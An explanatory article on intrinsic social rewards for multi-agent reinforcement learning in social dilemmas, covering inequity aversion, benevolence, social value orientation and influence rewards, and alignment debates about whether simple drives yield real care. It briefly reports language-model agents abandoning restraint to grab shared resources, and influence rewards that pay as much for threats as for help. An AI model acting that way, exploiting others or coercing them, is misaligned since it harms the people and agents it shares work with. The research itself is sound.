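# Producing prosocial behavior in artificial agents from simple intrinsic rewards

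## Intrinsic rewards, social dilemmas and the compact-generator hypothesis

Prosocial behavior is behavior that benefits others, whatever motivates it. Since the late 2010s, researchers have tried to produce it in artificial agents by adding a short social term to the reward the agents train on, such as a penalty for unequal payoffs (inequity aversion) or a bonus for influencing others. Most of this work uses small simulated worlds where several agents share a resource, though some now involves robots and language models. Part of the motivation is practical, since machines that work alongside people and other machines will need to cooperate. Some AI safety researchers also want to know whether human kindness grows out of a few innate drives plus a great deal of learning, and whether a machine could acquire it in a similar way.

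### Reinforcement learning and the source of rewards

Most of the proposals use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each time step the agent (the program that learns) receives information about the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a number, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, this total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, an apple 100 steps from now is worth about 37% as much as an apple now.

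This scheme doesn't specify where the reward comes from. Usually the task supplies it, as points in a game or apples in a simulated orchard. An intrinsic reward is a term that designers build into the agent to supplement or replace the task's payoff. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, concede that the boundary between the two kinds of reward is blurry, because all of an animal's reward signals arise inside it. They asked what a good reward would look like if evolution had to choose it. They assumed a fitness function that scores an agent's whole life, while the agent learns only from its reward. The optimal reward function is then the one under which agents achieve the highest expected fitness across a range of environments.

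In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, a simulated animal lives on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rises by one for every step on which the animal is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty animal cannot eat. The researchers searched through 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best purely fitness-based reward also penalized thirst. The best reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry only, and between 0.5 and 1 for being fed. Four numbers plus learning were therefore enough to produce an animal that travels back and forth between food and water wherever they are. But fitness depended on the values chosen. It peaked when thirst lowered a hungry animal's reward by a further 0.04, and some rewards made quenching thirst so attractive that the animals ate too little.

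A companion experiment put the food in boxes, and in one version the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the animal's life. The best reward in that version made opening a box slightly less unpleasant than doing nothing. The animals therefore opened boxes early in life, without any benefit, and were ready to get the food when it appeared.

In both cases the intrinsic reward indirectly serves the animal's own fitness. A social reward can do something similar by steering agents toward cooperation that eventually raises each agent's payoff. It can also make an agent give up payoff it never recovers. Whether the result should be described as care depends heavily on which of these happens.

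### The prisoner's dilemma

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by defecting, but all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time and cannot hold each other to an agreement. In the version below, each cell lists the row player's payoff and then the column player's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
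|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does: 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, distinguish two temptations to defect, both present in this game: greed, the desire for 5 rather than 3, and fear, the wish to avoid the 0.

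Real social dilemmas are seldom a single choice between two options. People who share a fishery or an irrigation canal have to work out what cooperating consists of, and then keep doing it. Researchers model this with sequential social dilemmas, which play out over many steps in a simulated world and make cooperation a course of action that agents must learn. Hughes and colleagues define these dilemmas for N players. Let R_c(ℓ) be the average payoff to cooperators when ℓ players cooperate, and R_d(ℓ) the average payoff to defectors. Universal cooperation must give each player a higher average payoff than universal defection, R_c(N) > R_d(0), and a higher one than a cooperator gets when exploited by defectors. Defectors must also get a higher average payoff than cooperators when few players cooperate (fear) or when many do (greed).

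### Cleanup and Harvest

Two grid games from that 2018 study have become standard tests. In both, an agent gets 1 point per apple eaten and no other positive reward. Agents can also fire a fining beam, which takes 1 point from the agent that fires it and 50 from the agent it hits.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, and a river some distance away supplies the field with water. Waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 on each step. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and they stop growing once it covers 40 percent of the river. Each episode begins with the river too dirty for any apples to grow, so some agent has to leave the field and clean the river. Cleaning earns no reward, and its benefit goes to whichever agents are in the field to collect the apples.

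Harvest requires restraint instead of work. An empty cell regrows an apple with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two cells of it: 0.05 per step with three or more, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one, and zero with none. An empty cell therefore takes about 20 steps on average to regrow an apple when three or more are nearby, and about 200 when only one is. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch gains one point, but no more apples grow there for the rest of the episode.

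To check that these games are dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues had to create cooperators and defectors. In Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the others a small share in the group's reward. In Harvest, they barred some agents from picking in sparse areas. They then compared payoffs in mixed groups and found that the conditions above held. Cleanup also meets these conditions when people play it, according to *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025). The temptation in that game is greed, because when four others are already contributing, the fifth player earns more by collecting apples.

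### Why ordinary learners fail

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents on the task reward alone, and the groups failed to reach good outcomes in either game. They attribute the failure to the collective action problem shown in the payoff table and to the difficulty of temporal credit assignment. The learning algorithm has to connect an apple eaten now with an empty orchard hundreds of steps later, while several other agents are changing their behavior. Discounting makes this harder because it gives less weight to later damage.

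Harvest shows the failure most clearly. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), the collective reward of ordinary learners rose sharply early in training, peaked, and then fell to a much lower level because the agents had become too good at picking apples. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, found that group size determines whether this happens. They trained selfish agents in a version of Harvest and added players one at a time. The orchard stayed healthy in all five training runs with two to four players, but collapsed with five to seven. An agent that takes an apple keeps the whole apple but bears only its share of the lost regrowth, and that share shrinks as more players join.

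The results in Cleanup are less clear. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) reports that agents trained with a standard algorithm and no social term rarely clean. But the selfish agents of Willis and colleagues did clean, though too late. In a recorded episode, three of the seven players cleaned the river at the start, left as soon as apples appeared, and came back when the apples ran out. Their training had started from a policy that had already learned to clean and harvest alone, in an easier setting where any cleaning produced some apples. So part of what looks like selfishness in Cleanup is probably a failure to discover that cleaning produces apples. A social reward that gets agents to clean might fix their incentives, or it might just help them explore.

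Current language models allow a rough test of how much is due to ignorance, since they can read the rules and reason about them. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang et al., 2026) tested eight models in extended versions of both games, using teams of five copies of the same model and giving each team five attempts on each map. In the cleaning game, for nearly every model, fewer and fewer agents did the work over successive attempts. In the orchard game, every team ate the last apple before time ran out. Claude Opus 5.5 kept its orchard alive longest and worked out that waiting for regrowth yielded more apples. By the third attempt, though, its agents had mostly given up on waiting, and one wrote: "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do". That agent understood the long-term consequences but still faced a collective action problem.

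Guo and colleagues also mixed five different models in one team. Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped, and it earned far less than it had among its own copies. In the orchard, it stopped holding back and ate as fast as the rest. The cleaning is weak evidence of generosity, because a lone cleaner still eats some of the apples it makes possible. The sample is also small, at three maps per game.

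### Helping, knowing, feeling and caring

An agent that cleans the river behaves prosocially even if it only wants apples, because "prosocial" describes the behavior's effect on others, not the agent's motive.

Cognitive empathy is knowing or estimating how another is doing, without necessarily being moved by it. A swindler needs plenty of it.

An agent has affective empathy when its own state or reward changes with how another is doing. In a grid game, this could be a term that lowers an agent's reward whenever it sees its neighbor go hungry. The agent might then feed the neighbor or learn to stay where it cannot see the neighbor.

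Concern for others is a disposition to benefit another for the other's sake, and it persists when helping brings no return. Usage varies, and Mohamed and colleagues use a term close to concern, "motivational empathy", for the drive to care about others' welfare and act on it. They pair it with cognitive empathy, but point out that most social rewards in this field skip the cognitive part because the designers give each agent the other agents' payoffs directly.

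### The compact-generator hypothesis

The compact-generator hypothesis is the claim that a short specification of innate drives, combined with a powerful learning process, can produce human-like values, including care for others. An agent's values depend on its drives, its learning process, and the experience it learns from. The hypothesis requires only the specification of the drives to be short, so the resulting values can be arbitrarily complex, much as the thirsty animal learned a detailed set of routes around a particular grid from four reward numbers.

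The compact-generator hypothesis has a weak form and a much stronger one. The weak form is that adding a short social term to the reward can make agents cooperate in dilemmas where the task reward alone does not. This is easy to show in the prisoner's dilemma. If each player's reward is the sum of both payoffs, cooperating yields 6 against a cooperator, compared with 5 for defecting, and 5 against a defector, compared with 2 for defecting. The strong form is that simple rewards can produce human-like care that persists in new situations, including ones where the agent has nothing to gain by helping.

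Evidence for the weak form is not automatically evidence for the strong one. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, explains why in *Niceness is unnatural*. Kindness helped human ancestors form alliances, but a reputation for honesty or a mind that others can easily read would have served much of the same purpose. An agent under pressure to cooperate could develop any of these traits.

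Human drives are far less compact than inequity aversion, which has only two adjustable weights. According to a comment on *Value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, estimates that the brain's innate steering machinery would take thousands of lines of pseudocode. That is small compared with everything an adult values, but far larger than any social reward that researchers have tried in a grid game.

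Byrnes is most closely associated with the hopeful side. He thinks the brain has a learning subsystem that starts out knowing almost nothing and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem that supplies the rewards. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he starts from the fact that humans, at least sometimes, end up compassionate and helpful, and that their innate drives are part of the reason. He argues that designers of a future brain-like AI could therefore study and adapt those drives. But he has serious reservations. He does not want designers to copy human instincts wholesale, because these include status-seeking and bloodlust, and because the same drives might produce different results without a human body, culture and pace of growing up. He also worries that an AI might extend its sympathy to the wrong things, such as teddy bears, and that human decency depends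 partly on the risk of getting caught, which a vastly more powerful system would not face.

The neurotechnology researcher Adam Marblestone, writing in Asterisk, finds the picture promising because it could explain how people feel shame in front of an admired colleague when no gene can encode "colleague". Byrnes proposes that circuits in the learning subsystem learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do, and so tie learned concepts to primitive reactions. A fixed set of instincts could then govern ideas that did not exist when those instincts evolved. Marblestone says that the details are unproven and might not carry over to a superintelligent machine. Some of his supporting evidence also counts against a very compact generator. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found a disproportionate share of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which suggests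 that the steering subsystem evolved a lot of detail.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, has that detail in mind. He has long held, as in *Complexity of value*, that preferences written in a small amount of code will not lead an AI to do acceptably right things. This alone does not refute the hypothesis, because his claim concerns an AI that cannot draw on further data from humans, and the hypothesis lets the agent learn. He answers the appeal to learning with an analogy in *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a written exchange with the blogger Scott Alexander. Some animals grow thicker fur in the cold, but the information about fur was not in the weather, since another species would not respond in the same way. Growing fur in response to cold takes more innate machinery than growing it regardless. By the same logic, a child who becomes kind in a kind family was born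 with the equipment to respond that way. Byrnes could accept all of this and still say that the equipment fits in a few thousand lines of code, but the analogy does rule out relying on a good upbringing to make up for missing drives.

Soares's main doubt is about the learner. People probably predict one another with the same mental machinery they use on themselves, so imagining someone else's pain sets off a little of their own. He and Yudkowsky describe this in *Human Values Are Contingent* as a shortcut that was available because one ape's brain resembles another's. An AI's mind doesn't resemble a human's in this way, so it would have to build its model of humans from scratch, in a format that may have nothing to do with how it represents itself. Soares offers this as one example of how much depends on architecture, and says it does not prove that AIs will lack empathy. But if he is right,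 the same few drives would produce different results in a different kind of mind, and designers who wanted empathy would have to build in the overlap between self and other rather than expect it to emerge.

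## Rewards that count other agents' payoffs

The most direct way to make an agent respond to how others are doing is to include their payoffs in its reward. Researchers have mostly used three formulas, all borrowed from models of human choice in economics and psychology. Each formula assumes that an agent can read the others' payoffs as numbers, which is easy to arrange in a simulation but rarely possible outside one.

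### Benevolence, social value orientation and inequity aversion

Benevolence adds a share of the other agent's payoff to the agent's own. If r_i is the agent's own payoff and r_j the other's, the reward is

u_i = r_i + w·r_j

An agent is selfish when w, the weight it puts on the other agent's payoff r_j, is 0, and it counts both agents' payoffs equally when w = 1. In larger groups, r_j is usually the average payoff of the other agents.

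Social value orientation is a psychologist's term for how someone prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. The orientations that *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) lists include a competitive one (maximizing one's lead), a prosocial one (maximizing collective welfare) and an altruistic one (maximizing what others get). In the simplest version, an angle φ sets the weights on the two payoffs:

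u_i = r_i·cos φ + r_j·sin φ

An angle of 0° is selfish, 45° is prosocial, 90° is altruistic and −45° is competitive. Dividing the formula by cos φ gives r_i + r_j·tan φ, so between 0° and 90° it is equivalent to benevolence with w = tan φ.

Many reinforcement learning studies use the angle differently, following McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*. They measure the angle that the payoffs actually form, θ = arctan(r_j / r_i), and penalize the agent for missing a target:

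u_i = r_i − k·|φ − θ|

Here the angle sets a target ratio between the payoffs themselves, so an agent with a 45° target avoids the penalty whenever both payoffs are equal, however small they are.

Inequity aversion comes from a 1999 model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, which Hughes and colleagues give for N players as

u_i = r_i − α/(N−1) · Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N−1) · Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

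where the sums run over all the other players. The α term penalizes having less than others (disadvantageous inequity), and the β term penalizes having more (advantageous inequity). Hughes and colleagues call these reductionist models of envy and guilt. Fehr and Schmidt argued that most people have a larger α than β, but the evidence on that is mixed.

### How each term changes the prisoner's dilemma

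The table below applies the formulas to the earlier prisoner's dilemma, from one player's point of view. In the last two columns, p is the penalty for missing the target angle by 45°.

| Outcome | Own payoff, other's payoff | Benevolence | Inequity aversion | Target of 45° | Target of 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 + 3w | 3 | 3 | 3 − p |
| Only the other defects | 0, 5 | 5w | −5α | −p | 0 |
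| Only this player defects | 5, 0 | 5 | 5 − 5β | 5 − p | 5 − 2p |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1 + w | 1 | 1 | 1 − p |

A benevolent player does better by cooperating with a cooperator when 3 + 3w > 5, which means w > 2/3. Cooperating with a defector takes less benevolence, because 5w > 1 + w when w > 1/4. Above 2/3, cooperation is best whatever the other player does. Between 1/4 and 2/3, each player's best move is the opposite of the other's, so the game settles with one player defecting while the other cooperates.

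For an inequity-averse player, cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator when 3 > 5 − 5β, which means β > 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating yields −5α and defecting yields 1, so no value of α makes cooperating the better reply, and mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Raising α makes cooperation harder to reach. With β = 0.6, a player should cooperate if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same when α = 0, but more than about 86% likely when α = 1.

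The benevolence term rewards a player for the other's payoff, while the inequity-aversion term penalizes gaps between their payoffs. When a benevolent player cooperates with a defector, it gives up 1 point and the other gains 4, which raises its reward if w is above 1/4. For an inequity-averse player, the same move replaces an equal outcome with a gap of 5. A benevolent player can therefore start cooperating on its own, but a selfish partner can exploit it forever. An inequity-averse player is harder to exploit, but it cooperates only if its partner is already likely to. It may also destroy wealth to close a gap, which benevolence never rewards. If the other player has 5 points and it has none, destroying those points raises its reward by 5α.

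The target version of social value orientation can behave like either term, depending on the target angle. With a 45° target, mutual defection stays an equilibrium however large the penalty is, as it does under inequity aversion. With a 90° target and p above 2, cooperation is always best. A 45° orientation therefore guarantees cooperation under the weighted sum, where it corresponds to w = 1, but not under the target formula.

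### Prosocial learners in stag hunts

For β between 0.4 and 0.8, inequity aversion turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, two players who hunt together get the best payoff, a player who hunts alone gets the worst, and foraging gives a safe payoff in between. Neither player gains by abandoning a partner who hunts, so cooperation depends on each trusting the other to hunt. Learners often end up foraging, because a little doubt about whether the partner will hunt makes hunting look bad, and each refusal to hunt increases the partner's doubt.

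Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, asked whether making agents prosocial could break this spiral. Each agent's reward was a weighted average of the two players' payoffs, with equal weights for fully prosocial agents, which corresponds to w = 1. In their basic game, each player gets 2 points for hunting together and 1 for foraging. Suppose a player who hunts alone loses 2 points. A selfish agent should then hunt only if it is at least 75% confident that its partner will hunt, but a fully prosocial agent needs only 37.5% confidence. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that making either player more prosocial enlarges the set of starting beliefs from which both end up hunting. If even one player is prosocial enough, joint hunting is the only stable outcome.

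In simulations of the two-player game, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. In groups of five, making one agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that everyone would hunt if the other four played only with that agent, but had little influence if all five played with one another. In a "weak-link" game, where the least hardworking member determines the group's success, coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial.

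The effect also appeared in small grid games and a version of the video game Pong, but its strength varied. Having one prosocial agent helped in a game about waiting for plants to ripen, because a partner could easily come across ripe plants and learn that waiting brings more reward. It helped little in a grid version of the stag hunt, where the stag chases the nearest agent. An agent learning by trial and error therefore tends to meet the stag alone, and even a prosocial agent learns to stay away.

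These gains require no lasting sacrifice, because the prosocial agent itself earns more once its partner learns to hunt. A selfish designer would therefore have reason to build one. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that this argument fails in true social dilemmas, where a partner may exploit the prosocial agent.

### Inequity aversion over time

Hughes and colleagues took on the harder case, in Cleanup and Harvest. They could not apply Fehr and Schmidt's formula directly, because agents eat apples at different moments. An agent that had just eaten one would count as ahead for a single step and then as equal again. They therefore gave each agent a decaying trace of its rewards,

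e_i(t) = γλ·e_i(t−1) + r_i(t)

where γ is the discount factor and λ is an adjustable constant. The penalties compare these traces instead of the payoffs of the moment, and every agent can see everyone's trace.

The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. That β is only an eighth of the prisoner's dilemma threshold, but the penalty applies on every step until the trace fades. If the trace decays by 2.5% per step, one apple adds 1 + 0.975 + 0.975² + … = 40 to the agent's trace, summed over all steps. An agent that stays ahead of everyone therefore loses 0.05 × 40 = 2 points, before discounting, for an apple worth 1.

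The researchers trained groups of five agents, each learning independently with a standard algorithm. They tested aversion to being ahead and aversion to being behind separately, and varied how many agents had each one. In Cleanup, only aversion to being ahead improved cooperation. When all five agents had it, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste and the group collected many apples.

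In Harvest, the pattern was the opposite. Aversion to being ahead helped only a little, even when all five agents had it, while aversion to being behind helped much more and worked even when only one agent had it. That agent fined the others that took too much. With α = 5 and four other agents, an agent that is ten points behind one of them loses 12.5 points of reward per step, and it can close the gap by giving up 1 point to issue a fine. The fines also destroyed a huge part of what the group earned, so the group ate far more apples than its total score suggests.

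Hughes and colleagues explain the reversal by what each feeling makes easy to learn. An agent that is ahead in Cleanup can shrink the gap fastest by cleaning, which creates apples for the others. Fining a free-rider doesn't make cleaning more attractive to it. In Harvest, the gap between agents depends on a rapidly changing arrangement of apples, so guilt is a poor signal of whether to leave a particular apple on the tree. A fine, by contrast, arrives just when and where an agent overeats.

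Hughes and colleagues also give a simple mathematical argument. Suppose that in the short run cooperators earn c and defectors earn a larger amount d, and that a share s of a large group cooperates. If guilt has weight g and depends on how far an agent is above the group's average, a defector's reward becomes d − g(d − c)s, which is less than c only when s > 1/g. Guilt can therefore sustain cooperation once enough agents cooperate, but it cannot start it. Hughes and colleagues argue that early learning produces several cooperators in Cleanup, but mostly defectors in Harvest, which a policing agent needs.

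When the researchers delayed the social penalty, its benefit disappeared in both games. This suggests that inequity aversion works partly by replacing a distant consequence, which agents struggle to learn from, with an immediate one.

Three simpler games isolated the preferences from these learning effects. Two agents sat in separate rooms with apples, and one could press a button. Selfish agents never pressed it. Agents averse to being ahead pressed it to send their own uneaten apples to the other room, although they could only lose apples by doing so. Agents averse to being behind pressed a button that deleted a richer neighbor's apples, although they gained none themselves. The same short formula produces both behaviors, which resemble generosity and spite.

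One conference reviewer of the paper by Hughes and colleagues recommended acceptance but asked what the research was for. The reviewer argued that researchers who control every agent could train them all on the group's total reward, and that if they control only some, guilt makes those agents easy to exploit. If the goal is to explain how such feelings evolve, the reviewer thought the paper should show how each type of agent fares in mixed groups. Another reviewer found no theoretical results and thought the experiments looked cherry-picked, but adjusted the score after the authors replied.

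The published paper says that training on the group's total reward assumes altruism without explaining how individuals develop it, and that it works badly in large groups, where most of an agent's reward has nothing to do with its own actions. The paper concedes that guilty agents are "quite exploitable", since they succeed only when most of the group is guilty.

### Social rewards found by simulated evolution

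Several of the same researchers then used evolution to set the social term. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018), a neural network with two hidden units combined the reward traces of all five players into a single number, which each agent added to its task reward as an intrinsic reward. Agents learned their behavior within their lifetimes, while the network's weights changed slowly by mutation and selection across a population of 50.

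Without a social term, groups scored about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest, which is what they get by eating every apple as fast as they can. The researchers then gave each agent its own evolving reward network, matched agents at random, and selected networks by the individual's own score. Cleanup stayed at the baseline and Harvest improved only moderately. Evolutionary theory predicts this, because an agent whose reward makes it help others loses out to the agents it helps.

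Grouping cooperative agents together solved the problem, but only when combined with a social reward network. Another solution was to give all five players in a game the same reward network and select that network by the group's total score, while still selecting each agent's behavior by its own score. The second solution matched the performance of hand-designed inequity aversion, even when players were grouped at random.

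The evolved rewards differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights shrank to nearly zero, and Wang and colleagues interpret the result as a simple rule that other agents' rewards are rewarding, which is close to benevolence. In Harvest, both weights grew large with opposite signs, perhaps because agents there also had to keep others from eating too many apples. So even two apple-picking games seem to require different social terms in the reward. The experiment does not show how kindness would arise without a designer, because the successful version relied on selection for the good of the group.

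### Altruists and mixed groups

McKee and colleagues tested whether groups do better when their members have different orientations. They trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches. Every agent in some populations had the same target angle, while in others the angles varied around an average with a standard deviation of about 6° to 11°. The table shows some of the results, where an equality of 1 means that all agents earned the same.

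| Population | HarvestPatch: total return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° (prosocial) | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The prosocial agents did almost as badly as the selfish ones in Cleanup. This fits the arithmetic above, since a 45° target can be met when everyone has next to nothing. The altruists produced far more but divided it very unequally. An agent meets a 90° target only by having nothing while others have something, so some agents have to eat the apples for the others to meet it. Most of the altruists supported the group, while a few mainly ate the apples.

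The median agent earned significantly more in mixed populations than in uniform ones, and McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps. But the best mixed populations had an average angle of 75°, which no uniform population had, so their success may come from a better angle instead of from variety. At 45°, where there were both mixed and uniform populations, mixing made little difference. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of angles went with a slightly higher median return in HarvestPatch when the average angle was high, but there was no significant effect in Cleanup. The researchers also set the penalty's strength by testing uniform groups of altruists, which may have put the other orientations at a disadvantage.

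Within two of the successful mixed populations, the angle did predict behavior. Agents with higher angles left more of the last apples uneaten, kept farther from others and cleaned more. They were also more likely to head for the river while apples were still in view.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides nine sequential social dilemmas in which agents train at least 50 times faster than in an earlier standard benchmark. It also includes target angles and a newer scheme called reward exchange, in which each agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. This works like benevolence with w = (1 − s)/s, except that the group's total reward stays the same. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperation is always the best choice only if players give away more than 40% of their payoffs.

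Other recent work combines the terms. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* uses the reward

u = (a·r_self^ρ + (1 − a)·r_other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

With ρ = 1, the reward is a weighted sum, like benevolence. As ρ falls, unequal payoffs count for less, until only the smaller payoff matters. The agents also compare expected future rewards instead of past ones, so an agent that is cleaning now gets credit for the apples it expects to eat later.

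In a two-player Cleanup where the cleaning beam failed half the time, both agents learned to clean in nine of ten training runs with the combined reward, two of ten with inequity aversion, and none with selfish rewards. Pairs with the combined reward collected 0.31 points per step, compared with 0.14 for inequity-averse pairs and 0.12 for selfish pairs. In Harvest, pairs with the combined reward scored 0.72, selfish pairs 0.49, and inequity-averse pairs 0.43. When the researchers varied the reward's two parts separately, altruism increased the amount of cleaning in Cleanup and fairness spread it more evenly. However, these results cover only pairs of agents, and the researchers tuned the combined reward's weights for each game.

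Mohamed and colleagues provide some support for the reviewer who suspected cherry-picking. In 2026 they retrained inequity-averse agents with a newer algorithm. These agents could see others' rewards and served as a comparison for agents that could not, which were the study's main interest. In a seven-player orchard game like Harvest, the inequity-averse groups' total reward averaged −1,935. Each successful fine removes 51 points from the group, so that total equals the loss from about 38 fines per episode with no apples eaten. In the 2018 experiments a single envious agent had policed the orchard, but here all seven were envious, and they mostly stopped harvesting or fired at one another.

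In Cleanup, a strong penalty on being ahead made the agents stop eating. An agent that has just eaten an apple looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples too. Benevolent agents avoided this and produced 1,530 apples per episode, more than any other type. But the two poorest of the five did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing throughout training. McKee's altruists had shown the same weakness, because a reward that counts only the others' average doesn't depend on which of them gets the apples.

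All of these experiments give every agent the same abilities and the same reward for an apple. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, dropped that assumption and found that fairness terms can then reward defection. They illustrate the problem with a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner has a previous conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens:

| | Repeat offender cooperates | Repeat offender defects |
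|---|---|---|
| **First offender cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **First offender defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

The repeat offender, whose payoff is listed second, is always behind. Defecting saves this prisoner one year whatever the first offender does, and it also shrinks the gap between them by three years. Aversion to being behind therefore increases the gain from defecting from 1 to 1 + 3α. The first offender is always ahead and, if β is above 1/3, does best by cooperating whatever the repeat offender does. The first offender then cooperates while the repeat offender defects.

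Demir and colleagues saw something similar when they trained ten agents in Harvest, five of which earned 0.5 per apple and five 1.5. Under inequity aversion, the low earners stopped moving. Under a target angle, they singled out the high earners and fired at them with a beam that removes an agent from the game for 25 steps.

Their main remedy is to rescale each agent's reward trace by the highest and lowest values it has reached so far in the episode, so that agents compare how well each is doing by its own standards. They also let designers set weights by hand to give more influential agents a stronger social term. Together with sharing information only between nearby agents, these changes restored cooperation among both low and high earners. But under this rescaling, an agent that has never had more than one apple counts as doing perfectly well when it gets another, so the group could overlook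 a member that has always been badly off.

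## Rewarding an agent for influencing others

The rewards in the previous section require each agent to have access to the others' rewards. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2019) proposed an influence reward that depends only on actions. It rewards an agent for changing what other agents do, whether or not the change helps anyone. Groups trained with it still collected more apples in Cleanup and Harvest than groups trained on the task reward alone.

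### How the reward works

Suppose agent k acts first and its partner, agent j, sees the action before choosing its own. The reward for k's action takes four steps to compute:

1. Agent k acts, and j's policy gives the probability of each action that j might take in response.
2. Agent k simulates the other actions it could have taken in the same situation, and predicts j's probabilities after each of them.
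3. Agent k averages all these sets of probabilities, weighting each by how likely k was to take the action that leads to it. The average describes how j would behave if it took no account of k.
4. The reward is the divergence between j's actual probabilities and this average.

With several partners, the rewards add up:

c_k = Σ_j D_KL[ p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ Σ_ã p(a_j | ã, s_j)·p(ã | s_j) ]

Here a_k is the action k took, ã runs over all the actions it could have taken, and s_j is the situation as j observes it. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL[p ‖ q] = Σ p(x)·ln(p(x)/q(x)), which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they become more different. The agent trains on a weighted sum of c_k and its task reward.

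Averaged over k's own choices, the reward for influencing one partner equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions:

I(A_k; A_j) = Σ p(a_k)·D_KL[ p(a_j | a_k) ‖ p(a_j) ]

Mutual information measures how much one agent's action reveals about the other's. Jaques and colleagues therefore describe the reward as a social form of empowerment, the measure of control over future states that the next section covers.

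### Information and threats earn the same reward

Suppose k sends one of two signals, each half the time. Its partner goes left with probability 0.9 after the first signal and 0.1 after the second, which averages to 0.5. Sending the first signal therefore earns

0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37

A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms. By symmetry, the agent earns the same reward for the second signal, so the mutual information is also 0.37 nats. It would be ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, if the partner always obeyed, and zero if the partner ignored the signals.

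The reward also depends on how varied k's behavior is. If k sent the first signal 90% of the time, it would earn 0.03 nats for that signal and 1.24 for the rare one, for an average of 0.15. An agent can't earn much by repeating one action, however strongly its partner responds to it.

Suppose an apple is equally likely to be on the left or the right. If the sender signals where it is, the partner finds it 90% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. If the sender instead points to the empty side and threatens to fine the partner for going to the other, the partner finds the apple only 10% of the time. Both signals earn 0.37 nats, because the formula includes only the probabilities of the partner's actions, not the consequences. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the same point, and Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might gain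 influence in a non-cooperative way.

### Results in Cleanup and Harvest

Jaques and colleagues ran three experiments with groups of five agents. The table shows the total reward each group collected by the end of training, with the best settings the researchers found.

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion (Hughes and colleagues) | 275 | 750 |
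| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat the ordinary learners, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. The researchers also tuned the weight of the influence reward separately for each game and version.

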